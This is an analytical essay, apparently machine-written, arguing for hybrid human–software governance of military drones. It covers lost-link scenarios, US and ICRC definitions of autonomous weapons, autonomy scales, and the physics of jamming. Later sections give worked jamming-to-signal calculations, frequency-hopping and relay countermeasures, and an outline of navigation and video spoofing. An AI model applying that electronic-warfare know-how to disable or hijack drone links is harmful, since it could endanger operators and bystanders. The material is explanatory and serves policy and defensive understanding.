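# Dependable autonomy for military and security drones and robots: the case for hybrid governance

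## The claim and the terms it depends on

Military and security drones and robots are machines that fly, drive, sail or dive with no person aboard. Armed forces use them to watch, to carry supplies and casualties, to lay and clear mines, and to strike. In Ukraine they have become the main means of attack, accounting for roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. The opponent in such a war attacks radio links, navigation, sensors, software and operators, which makes the battlefield a contested environment. Engineers, officers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much a machine should do by itself there. One answer is hybrid governance, the view that armed forces should divide authority between onboard software and a remote human because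 neither alone is dependable under attack.

Suppose an operator is flying an armed drone towards a radar vehicle she has picked out on her screen. Two minutes before the strike, the picture freezes and her commands stop getting through, which operators call lost link. The drone's camera, motors and warhead still work. Its software can abort the attack by turning back or coming down somewhere harmless. It can continue to the vehicle she chose and finish the attack using terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through its last seconds to a target a person has already designated. Or it can search for another target and attack whatever matches a stored pattern.

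Each option has a drawback. If the drone always aborts, anyone with a jammer, a transmitter that blocks the signal with noise, can stop the attack. If it continues, it acts on a judgement made two minutes earlier, and a bus may have pulled up beside the radar since then. If it searches, no person has chosen what it hits.

Armed forces already face all three. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to end its attack or ask the operator again if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If the link is lost, it can only end the attack. In June 2026, according to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new interceptor drone that continues. The operator selects an incoming aircraft and orders the engagement, and the drone completes the attack on its own. Homeland Security News Wire's *When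 Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a case of searching from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that ten drones lost their link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. His account deserves some caution because he works in the drone business.

### The control loop and what an opponent can do to it

A drone is a cyber-physical system, in which software, sensors, communications and moving parts form one loop, so a fault in the software or an attack on it has physical effects. The loop has five steps, which the drone repeats for as long as it runs.

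The machine senses its surroundings with cameras, radar or microphones, which an opponent can counter with camouflage and decoys. It locates itself, usually by satellite navigation and sometimes by matching camera images to a map. An opponent can jam the satellite signal or spoof it, which means replacing it with a false one. Software, a person or both then decide what the machine does next. An opponent can break into the software, tamper with a component before delivery, or work out which sensor pattern the weapon treats as a target and then hide or imitate it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, calls that pattern a target profile in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The machine then acts through motors, control surfaces and weapon release, and an opponent can shoot it down or physically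 disrupt its electronics. Finally, it communicates by sending pictures out and taking commands in. Bondar and Mande call this link a tether in the CSIS paper, and write that most of today's unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course if it is cut.

Each step uses the output of the one before it, so an error in one step can cause failures in later ones. A drone with a false position can recognise a military truck correctly and still attack it in the wrong town. Fixing a problem in one step can also affect another. A drone that steers by camera when its satellite signal fails avoids one kind of jamming, but it then depends on the camera both to navigate and to find its target.

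### Dependable against whom

Engineers call what a commander wants from this loop dependability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The paper also gives a second definition that provides a test, which is that a dependable system avoids service failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. The attributes of dependability include availability (readiness to serve), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences) and integrity (no improper alteration).

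These attributes can conflict. A drone that aborts at the first sign of interference is quite safe but hardly available, so its owner cannot depend on it for anything that matters. The US Department of Defense directive likewise defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, so a weapon that never engages does not qualify.

Reliability against chance faults gives little assurance against an adversary. A drone might have two ways of finding its position, each of which fails by chance on one flight in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both happen on the same flight once in ten thousand flights (0.01 × 0.01). But an opponent who jams the satellite signal and blinds the camera makes both fail at once, and will do it on the flight that threatens him. Avižienis and colleagues explain more generally that an external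 fault, such as a hostile signal, does harm only where it meets a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets it in. Chance faults rarely meet a vulnerability, but an attacker searches for one and uses it repeatedly.

In their scheme, a dependability specification must therefore name the classes of faults and the environment of use it covers. Ten thousand clean flights on a quiet test range support a claim about wear, weather and programming slips, but not about spoofing. The ICRC similarly concludes that hacking, spoofing and deception make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

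The taxonomy also distinguishes signalled failures, which the system detects and warns about, from unsignalled ones, and this matters for lost links. Jamming usually causes a signalled failure, because the loss of the link is easy to detect. Good spoofing goes unsignalled because every indicator stays normal. A rule such as "if the link fails, return home" therefore handles jamming, but a spoofed drone may never trigger it, or may fly to wherever the opponent has moved "home" on its map.

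### Automated, remotely operated, autonomous

An automated function follows a fixed rule for a foreseen event, as when a drone climbs after losing its signal. The US Department of Defense defines a remotely operated platform as one actively controlled by a person who is not aboard. An autonomous function chooses among actions based on sensor data, without asking a person. A single flight can involve all three, and a drone that navigates autonomously may still be unable to fire until a person approves.

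The loop terms describe how much control a person has over an engagement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person can do neither. Outlook India points out that these are not universally agreed legal categories. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive, argues in War on the Rocks for dropping the terms. He says they falsely imply continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that the human judgement that counts comes before launch. He is right that nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight, but the terms still capture a distinction that is urgent in a contested environment. A person on the loop can intervene only while the communications link works, so jamming that cuts the link makes a supervised weapon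 unsupervised without any change to its design.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

Most definitions are based on selecting and engaging, which mean choosing a specific target and applying force to it. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". It counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The 2012 version of the department's directive used the term "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the Pentagon dropped the word "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning is about the same.

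The ICRC definition has the same core but also describes the mechanism. After a human activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the use of force on the basis of a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike.

The two differ on borderline cases. The Pentagon has a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

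| Case | US Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Drone homes in on the vehicle its operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Missile fired at one tank formation finds its own tank | Semi-autonomous | Probably autonomous, since a target profile picks the tank |
| Ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Autonomous, in a crude form |
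| Software recommends targets to a person | Outside, unless part of a weapon system | Outside the paper's scope |

On either definition, the drone in the opening example is an autonomous weapon if it can search for another vehicle, but not if it can only abort or continue to the chosen one. A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is harder to classify. According to Outlook India's summary, a New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software then picked the precise target, apparently propane tanks. If the operators chose the station and the software chose only where to hit it, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If they chose only an area, it was autonomous. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Ukrainian air defence commanders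 inferred full autonomy because the wreckage had no apparent antenna for contact with an operator. Without an antenna, nobody could have intervened late in the flight, but operators could still have chosen the station before launch. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of these details.

### The dispute of 2026

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the Pentagon's directive within 90 days and review it every year. Bondar and Mande, who describe the order in the CSIS paper, want the directive's definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands weapons from elsewhere. They argue that the existing test is about function, and that software performs this function when it fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike. A definition limited to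 munitions would leave the software that makes the choice outside the rules on testing and accountability. Noah Tan (2026) takes a more modest position, stated in the title *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and calls for an update instead.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn draw the line differently in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, from October 2026. They separate the decision to begin an operation, the process of finding and approving targets, and the use of a weapon. They place software that recommends targets in the second stage and do not count it as a weapon system, because humans decide whether to pass a target on. This is closer to the CSIS proposal than it appears, since Bondar and Mande would cover only software that acts without an operator. The two positions differ on software whose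 recommendations a person approves so quickly that the approval adds nothing.

Loose wording has had consequences. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, the public rupture in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly over the difference between the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems", which is broad enough to include a supervised ship's gun from the 1980s. The AI companies' objection was also narrower than it sounded. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that they think such weapons are not ready yet but do not oppose them altogether. The CSIS paper is inconsistent about autonomy, stating both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

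Horowitz and Kahn would replace the question of whether a system is autonomous with how autonomous it is, which graded scales try to measure. Diplomats still treat it as a yes-or-no question. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in UN talks in September 2026 to describe these systems as one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. InfoCom calls this a definition, while Horowitz and Kahn use the more cautious term "characterisation".

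### What the law of war asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law applies to the attack whatever the label. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack the wounded or surrendering, and they may not attack civilians unless, and only for as long as, those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan and decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if the facts change.

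A lost link threatens that last duty most directly, since the operator who sees the bus can no longer stop the drone. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC treats the attack as starting at activation, while acknowledging that others disagree. The commander must therefore judge in advance whether every strike that might follow would be lawful, over the whole area and period of operation. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits, and very difficult or impossible where the targets are people, whose status can change within seconds.

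### Three versions of the claim

The case for dividing authority consists of a technical, a legal and a moral claim, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

The technical claim is that, under the same attacks, a machine whose authority is split among people, onboard software and independent safeguards will produce fewer unacceptable failures than one that relies on software alone or on a remote operator alone. Trials against an adaptive opponent could refute it if a machine controlled only by software or only by a remote operator completed as many missions with no more unintended engagements. A link between operator and machine that nobody manages to cut could also refute it. The claim would fail, too, if the handover between person and machine created a worse vulnerability than those it was meant to cover.

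The legal version of the claim is that humanitarian law requires human judgement about particular circumstances, and that people can supply some of this judgement before launch, provided the machine then stays within firm limits. The claim fails if the law lets a commander make every necessary judgement at launch, even for a weapon free to roam widely, because dividing authority may then be prudent but is not legally required. It also fails if the law requires a person to approve each strike, because an arrangement that lets the drone continue without contact is then unlawful as soon as the link drops.

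The moral claim is that identifiable people should remain answerable for killing, and should have enough influence over it for the blame to be fair. Field trials can't settle this. Opponents can argue that only the number of wrongful deaths matters, in which case the more accurate system is better whoever controls it. They can also argue that it is wrong for a machine to select a human target, however accurate it is. UN Secretary-General António Guterres takes this second view, calling autonomous targeting of people a moral red line in remarks reported by InfoCom. The claim also fails if the human role is nominal, because the person who takes the blame could never have changed the outcome.

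### Who holds which position

The case for full autonomy where it performs better starts from the weakness of the link between operator and machine. Horowitz, in War on the Rocks, points out that electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted systems in Ukraine. Bondar and Mande want machines that can take a goal and work out the route, the target and the means of attack, but they also call for systematic evaluation as autonomy expands.

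The simplest rule to state is that a human must approve every strike. According to Outlook India, Israel's armed forces describe their own targeting in similar terms, saying that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. Under this rule, a drone that has lost its link can only abort.

The main advocates of prohibition want to ban only some autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants to ban those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, Anews reports. The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and anti-personnel ones. For all others, it proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and human supervision with the means to intervene or deactivate.

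Hybrid governance has much in common with that second half of the ICRC's programme. It sets a mission envelope, meaning the limits on area, time, target type and number of engagements within which the machine may act without human approval. It also sets rules for when authority shifts between person and software. The disagreement is over what the envelope may contain. An advocate of hybrid governance could let the drone in the example look for a second radar vehicle inside a fenced airfield for the next five minutes. A supporter of approval for every strike would refuse. Most people would also refuse if the target were a man with a rifle.

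## Scales of autonomy and what they measure

Engineers have more often graded the autonomy of a whole machine, on a scale from full human control to none, than considered one decision in one situation, such as whether a drone that has lost its link may look for a second radar vehicle. Thomas Sheridan, who devised the best-known scale with William Verplank, explains in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

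### From ten levels to four functions

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about remotely operated vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects under water. Operators often had murky pictures and delayed signals, so it made sense to let a computer manage short stretches of the work. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how a person and a computer can share a decision.

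| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has decided; it may then carry out the decision |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
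| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it decides the person should know |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

For a weapon under jamming, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the operator's answer never arrives, a level 5 machine does nothing because it requires approval, while a level 6 machine goes ahead because it stops only for a veto. The top four levels differ mainly in what the computer reports, and no report gets through without a link.

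The ten levels focus on choosing an action and give little detail about the work that precedes it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore graded four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and implementing it. A strike drone might point its own camera and outline possible vehicles on the screen, leave the choice to the operator, and then steer itself to the one she picks. This drone would get a high grade for some functions and a low one for selecting an action.

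The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate. Parasuraman and colleagues started by observing that automation replaces some of what people do, but also changes their work and can create new coordination work. For one person commanding several uncrewed vehicles, the model supports heavily automating how information is gathered and analysed, but only moderately automating decisions unless the software is perfectly reliable. No software meets that condition against an opponent who is trying to deceive it. Heavily automating analysis also shapes the decision that follows. If the software outlines three vehicles out of twenty, the operator will probably choose among those three.

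### Adding the mission and the surroundings

Crossing an empty sea is easier for a drone than finding a particular truck in a town, even if it does both without a person's help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to capture this difference in its ALFUS framework. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) describes measures along three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. NIST groups the measures of mission complexity under tactical behaviour and tasking, collaboration, planning and analysis, and situation awareness. It calls the overall result contextual autonomous capability, meaning what the machine can do alone on a given mission in given surroundings.

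RoboticLab's teaching text *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model of how to combine several test metrics into a level. The framework does not supply a ready-made test, and in an early account of it, Messina and Albus expected users to derive their own version for each mission.

The three scores are more useful separately than averaged into a single number. Suppose one drone scores 8 out of 10 for human independence, 3 for its mission and 4 for its surroundings, while another scores 3, 8 and 4. Both average 5, but the first does a simple job almost alone, and the second does a difficult job under close control. A commander who sees only the average can't tell them apart.

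The car industry's scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. Its six levels run from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives or watches the road throughout. At level 3 the system drives but can ask the person to take over. At level 4 the system drives only under stated conditions, but it handles its own failures, typically by bringing the car to a safe stop. At level 5 it can drive wherever a human driver could.

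Engineers call those stated conditions the operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road type. According to the international standard *Road Vehicles*, the concept matters mainly at levels 3 and 4, because a level 5 domain has no limits.

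A car's operational design domain resembles the mission envelope of an armed drone, but the drone faces opponents who can deliberately push it outside its domain. A spoofed drone may not detect that this has happened. Like any dependability specification, a domain for a contested environment would have to list the attacks it covers. It would also have to state how the drone detects that it has left the domain. The safe stop used for cars is also hard to apply to drones, because a drone with a warhead may have nowhere harmless to come down.

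J3016 also leaves out systems that only inform or warn the driver, because they don't change the driver's role. By the same reasoning, software that recommends targets would have no level. Parasuraman and colleagues would grade it under analysis, and that grade is more useful to an officer who has to decide how much to trust the software's recommendations.

### The case against a single ladder

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. It argued that the levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. The board wanted designers to state which cognitive functions belong to people and which to the computer, and to vary that division with the phase of the mission and the level of command. For example, an aircraft may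 fly to its target without help but need a great deal of control once it arrives.

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues went further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), which lists as myths the ideas that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels give a sound scientific basis for planning its development. They point out that "autonomy" covers both self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, the freedom to choose what to do. A single scale can give the same level to a drone that recognises tanks very well but is not allowed to attack them and to a more worrying one that is allowed to attack them but recognises them badly.

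Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed three separate dimensions of autonomy in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015): the relationship between the human and the machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision it makes. A landmine shows why they kept these separate. It acts without human involvement and is about as simple as a weapon can be, yet it decides whether to kill. Software that plans a drone's route around bad weather can also work without a person and is far more complex, but few people would object to it.

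Another problem with a ladder of autonomy levels is that each step towards automation looks like a step away from human control. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as independent and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. A drone has both if it steers itself accurately and its operator can cancel the attack. Jamming takes away the operator's control, so Shneiderman's aim is harder to achieve in a contested environment than in most of the applications he had in mind.

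Some researchers also doubt that levels predict how people behave. In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that existing models may not describe operators in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often disagree with real-life observations. They want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems of real operating environments. Sheridan answers the complaint that the ten levels don't guide design by saying that he and Verplank never intended them to. This is a fair defence of the 1978 list, but it doesn't help an organisation that has used such a list as a design target.

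### Why simple categories survive

People who buy, test and regulate drones still need categories. Messina and Albus argued for widely recognised standard definitions because unmanned systems vary so much in capability and purpose. RoboticLab adds that regulators might apply different rules at different levels, and that planners sometimes need to forecast how a system will perform. Shared terms can also remain in use after the scale that introduced them. For example, the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) takes its definition of teleoperation from ALFUS.

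The argument is strongest for contracts and law. A contract needs requirements that a supplier can clearly fail to meet, and "the operator and the software shall collaborate appropriately" is too vague for that. A court or treaty body also needs a threshold, which a profile on several dimensions doesn't provide.

A threshold can apply to a single task rather than the whole machine, though. eVTOL News, an aviation trade publication, maintains that "autonomous" is a binary word because an actor performs a given task either autonomously or under supervision. This is compatible with grading, since one drone performs many tasks and can be autonomous in some and supervised in others. The Pentagon's directive already takes roughly this approach, because it applies its threshold only to selecting and engaging targets.

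A threshold at the top of an autonomy scale works less well, because if negotiators set the top level so high that no weapon reaches it, a ban on that level prohibits nothing. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that no benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous is universally accepted. They add that when China publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, it relied on criteria they consider technologically and logically implausible.

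### Two scales from 2026

Recent proposals take much of this criticism into account. In *Designing by Degree* (2026), van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, adapted an eight-level NASA scale for uncrewed naval vessels. They named each level, specified whether the human is in, on or out of the loop, and graded four steps separately: observing, orienting (making sense of what the sensors show), deciding and acting.

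Two naval experts tried interfaces built for levels 4 and 6 in a scenario that became steadily more urgent. At level 4, the software proposes tasks and the person selects one. At level 6, the person sets goals, and the software generates tasks and starts the best one. Neither level suited every situation, so the team combined them in a version where the software gathers and interprets information largely by itself, while people approve escalatory actions. Two more experts evaluated this version and also favoured different levels for different steps. Four people are a very small sample, but their preference matches what the Defense Science Board had recommended.

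The new labels still need careful reading. The TNO team classes level 4 as human in the loop, yet the software proceeds with its own proposal if the person selects nothing within a set time. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, that is closer to level 6, because the software treats the lack of a response as consent. An opponent can prevent a response by jamming the communications link.

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) starts from the principle that being able to do a task does not give a robot permission to do it. ARC, short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, is a proposal for civilian robots that the company Wybe Labs published in September 2026 as a preprint without peer review. Its main example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. ARC combines safety tests of the AI model, independent certification of the whole robot, and a grant that authorises one robot to do one class of task at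 one site. The same robot can therefore hold a high autonomy level in a warehouse and a low one in a care home.

Each grant has an autonomy level from A0, where a person operates the robot remotely, to A5, "open autonomy", which has neither supervision nor limits. A5 has no conformance path, so no body of evidence would qualify a robot for it. Eide and Holt omitted the path because they think the available evidence cannot support operation at that level.

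A robot qualifies for the lower levels through supervised work. The illustrative requirements for A3, conditional autonomy, in a care home include at least 400 supervised hours and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. Over 400 hours this allows one intervention, so passing is weak evidence that the robot's true rate is within the limit. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs help 1.2 times per 100 hours on average, almost five times the limit, would still pass about one time in twenty. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated the thresholds empirically.

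If a robot stops meeting the conditions of its grant, ARC automatically suspends the grant and lowers it by one level. This is sensible in a care home, where a lower level brings closer supervision and the robot's fallback procedure ends with it waiting for a person to arrive. But a jammed drone can't be supervised more closely, because it has lost the link that supervision requires. A drone that starts searching for targets when its link fails does the opposite of what ARC prescribes, because it gains authority as its conditions get worse. A drone that destroys itself on its first attack will also never log 400 hours, so any earned permission would have to belong to the drone model and its software version.

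Some of ARC's other rules transfer more easily to military systems. Evidence from a controlled industrial site does not count towards a grant in a care home, and evidence from a care home does not count in a private household. A military version could exclude flights on a quiet test range from the evidence for permission to operate under jamming. ARC also caps the level of robots that keep learning after certification, because their behaviour may drift from what the assessors tested. The same concern applies to a drone whose maker changes its target recognition between missions.

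### One drone on three scales

The autonomy grade of the strike drone from the opening example depends heavily on when it is graded. Suppose the drone's software outlines several vehicles on the screen, and the operator then picks the radar vehicle. After that, the drone steers itself, and she can call it off until an opponent jams the link.

| Scale | Link working | Link lost, drone continues to the chosen vehicle | Link lost, drone searches for another vehicle |
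|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 2: the software offers options and the operator chooses | Still level 2 for the choice of target, although she can no longer cancel | Level 10, or as near to it as the scale allows |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Analysis partly automated, selection manual, steering automated | Analysis and steering fully automated, selection still manual | All four functions fully automated |
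| van Tuijn and colleagues | Level 3, "Informed": human in the loop | No clean fit: a task assigned as at level 3, with no further contact, as at level 8 | Level 8, "Mission delegation": human out of the loop |

The drone has the same hardware and software in every column. If its owner has programmed it to search, a jammer is enough to move it from level 2 to level 10. The middle column is harder to grade because the operator chose the target, which is what Sheridan and Verplank's levels record, but cannot react if a bus pulls up beside the target.

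If the drone had aborted instead, it would also have made that decision without a person. A scale that measures only independence from humans could give turning for home a high level, just as it does searching for a target. Scharre and Horowitz's separate dimension for the type of decision is useful because it distinguishes the two.

On a scale like the car industry's, a drone's grade might not change when it is jammed. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international counterpart of J3016, bases levels on the role each actor is expected to play by design, which may differ from what the actor does. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. By the same convention, the operator of a jammed drone would still be its supervisor. The convention helps assign responsibility, since people can't escape a duty by neglecting it, but this operator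 can't stop the drone even though she has neglected nothing.

### What a commander can learn from a level

An autonomy level is useful to a commander if it specifies the function and the state of the link. A commander told "level 2 for target selection with a link, level 10 without" knows how many operators to assign and which judgements to make before launch. Neither "level 2" alone nor "semi-autonomous" would show that the level changes without a link.

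Even the fuller label doesn't show a drone's error rate or whether an attack would be lawful. Two drones can both search at level 10 even if one misidentifies 1 target in 100 and the other 1 in 5. To know the error rate, the commander needs test results from flights in contested conditions without an operator's help. A drone may have a spotless record at level 2 only because people kept choosing the right vehicle for it.

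## How remote control fails when the enemy attacks the link

An operator can keep choosing the right vehicle only while she is alive and has a command link to the drone, a video link back from it, and a position fix. The command link carries orders to turn, climb or arm the warhead, which need little data, while video needs far more. Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small craft, steer by watching the camera picture through goggles, so they can often manage without a position fix but not without video.

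An autonomous drone that loses its command and video links will continue its mission, but the loss is much more critical for a less autonomous one, according to *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security. The survey describes an outage of more than a few seconds as unacceptable on flights beyond the operator's line of sight.

### Why distance favours the jammer

The textbook *EW 102* stresses that jamming works only on receivers. The jammer's power therefore has to reach the drone to block commands, and to block the video it has to reach the ground station, which may be kilometres behind the front.

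Engineers compare the jammer's signal with the wanted one at the receiver, using the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S. In free space, meaning a clear line of sight with no reflections, it is:

J/S = (Pj·Gj / Ps·Gs) · (ds/dj)²

P is transmitter power, G is antenna gain (how strongly the antenna concentrates that power towards the receiver) and d is the distance to the receiver. The letter j marks the jammer and s the wanted signal. The distances are squared because a signal spreads out as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power.

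Suppose an operator transmits 1 watt from 5 km away, and a 10-watt jammer with the same antenna gain sits 500 m from the drone. The jammer has ten times the power and is ten times closer, so J/S is 10 × 10², or 1,000. In decibels (dB), where every factor of ten adds 10, that is 30 dB. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) explains that the jammer and the signal are equally strong at 0 dB, and that jamming is usually ineffective below that.

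The ratio changes during the flight. The following figures for the command link are for a jammer that is beside the target, 5.5 km from the operator, and a drone that flies straight from the operator to the target.

| Drone's distance from operator | Drone's distance from jammer | J/S | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4.5 km | 0.5 | −3 dB |
| 2.75 km | 2.75 km | 10 | 10 dB |
| 4.5 km | 1 km | 200 | 23 dB |
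| 5 km | 500 m | 1,000 | 30 dB |
| 5.4 km | 100 m | 29,000 | 45 dB |

The jammer's signal becomes stronger than the operator's after about 1.3 km and keeps getting stronger all the way to the target. Remote control is therefore weakest in the last seconds, when the operator would call off the attack if a bus pulled up.

The video link is harder to jam. If the drone transmits 1 watt from 5 km away, the same jammer has an advantage of only about 8 to 1 at the ground station, and a hill between the jammer and the station can remove even that. An operator may therefore see the bus clearly but be unable to turn the drone away. Warrington ranks such one-way communication as the jammer's second-best result, after blocking both directions.

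Free-space propagation is a fair approximation for a drone well above the ground. For radios near the surface, Warrington uses a formula in which signal strength falls with the fourth power of distance and rises with antenna height. In his example, a radio 4 km from a jammer can receive a second radio up to 2.5 km away, and moving the jammer 1 km closer cuts this range to 1.9 km. A jammer near the target is usually much closer to a ground robot than the operator is, which gives the jammer a larger advantage under this formula than in free space.

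Jamming may also degrade a link without breaking it. *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) lists lost data packets, delays and unstable control among the effects of jamming. A degraded link may be worse than a lost one, because the operator is still giving orders based on a late, incomplete picture and the drone's lost-link rule has not taken over.

### Hopping, antennas and relays

A frequency-hopping radio switches channels in an order known to both ends of the link but not to the jammer. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a design for a drone telemetry receiver, considers a link with eight channels. A jammer that covers all eight hits every burst of data, but it has to spread its power across them, so the power in each channel is 9 dB lower. A jammer that covers a quarter of the channels hits a quarter of the bursts, and one that sweeps blindly from channel to channel hits about an eighth.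 A follower jammer is harder to evade, because it listens for each hop and then jams the new channel. Whether it succeeds depends on how long the radio stays on a channel and how fast the jammer reacts, so the study covers rates from 6,250 to 100,000 hops a second.

Cheap radios give less protection. *UAV Traffic Management* describes how researchers built a jammer from a simple software-defined radio and tested it on two generic remote-control systems. At a fixed power, its effective distance was 2.4 times that of a sweeping jammer against one system and 5.7 times against the other.

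Directional antennas help against jamming because the operator and the jammer usually lie in different directions from the drone. An antenna that favours signals from behind over signals from ahead by a factor of 100 cuts the jammer's advantage by 20 dB, provided it keeps pointing the right way as the drone turns. The ground station benefits less, because if the drone is heading straight for the jammer, an antenna aimed at the drone also points at the jammer.

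A relay shortens the distance the wanted signal has to travel. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, spent time with Ukrainian units in 2025. His paper *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes reconnaissance drones that serve as relays and bomber drones that put relays in place. In the example above, a 1-watt relay 1 km from the drone would reduce the jammer's advantage from 30 dB to 16 dB. Adding the directional antenna would reduce it to −4 dB, and the operator would regain control of the drone. The opponent could then regain a 6 dB advantage with a 100-watt jammer, or shoot down the relay.

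An operator can lose her drone to jamming from a neighbouring unit that is protecting itself. Watling found that jamming also degrades a force's own systems, and that units sometimes have to coordinate it down to platoon level, where vehicles may carry countermeasures that interfere with their own radios.

### Delay over satellite links

Satellites let an operator control a drone from another continent, but they delay both the video and the commands. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at about 35,800 km. A signal travels at least 71,600 km up to it and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The video reaches the operator at least that late, and her command takes as long to reach the drone, so nearly half a second passes between an event and the drone's response. Video encoding and the operator's reaction time add to this delay.

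A van at 50 km/h moves 7 metres during a half-second delay. A large drone circling at altitude on autopilot can tolerate that delay because its operator is mostly watching and giving occasional orders, but an FPV pilot can't. Watling reports that FPV pilots need connections with extremely low delay and have to stay in one place while flying. Satellites in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, cut the signal's travel time to thousandths of a second, although routing through ground stations adds some delay.

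Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to move drone operators off the battlefield. His near-term goal, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country. This would protect operators, but the arithmetic in the table still applies wherever the last stretch of the connection is a radio link near the front.

### False positions and stolen pictures

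Navigation signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a spoofer needs little power to drown them out with its own. It first imitates the real signals closely enough that the drone's receiver locks on to the copies, then gradually shifts them. The drone corrects for an error that does not exist and drifts off course. *Cybersecurity of High-Altitude Platform Stations* (2025) describes a simpler variant, in which an attacker records valid signals and retransmits them with altered timing. The same method works on video, where prerecorded frames can replace the live picture.

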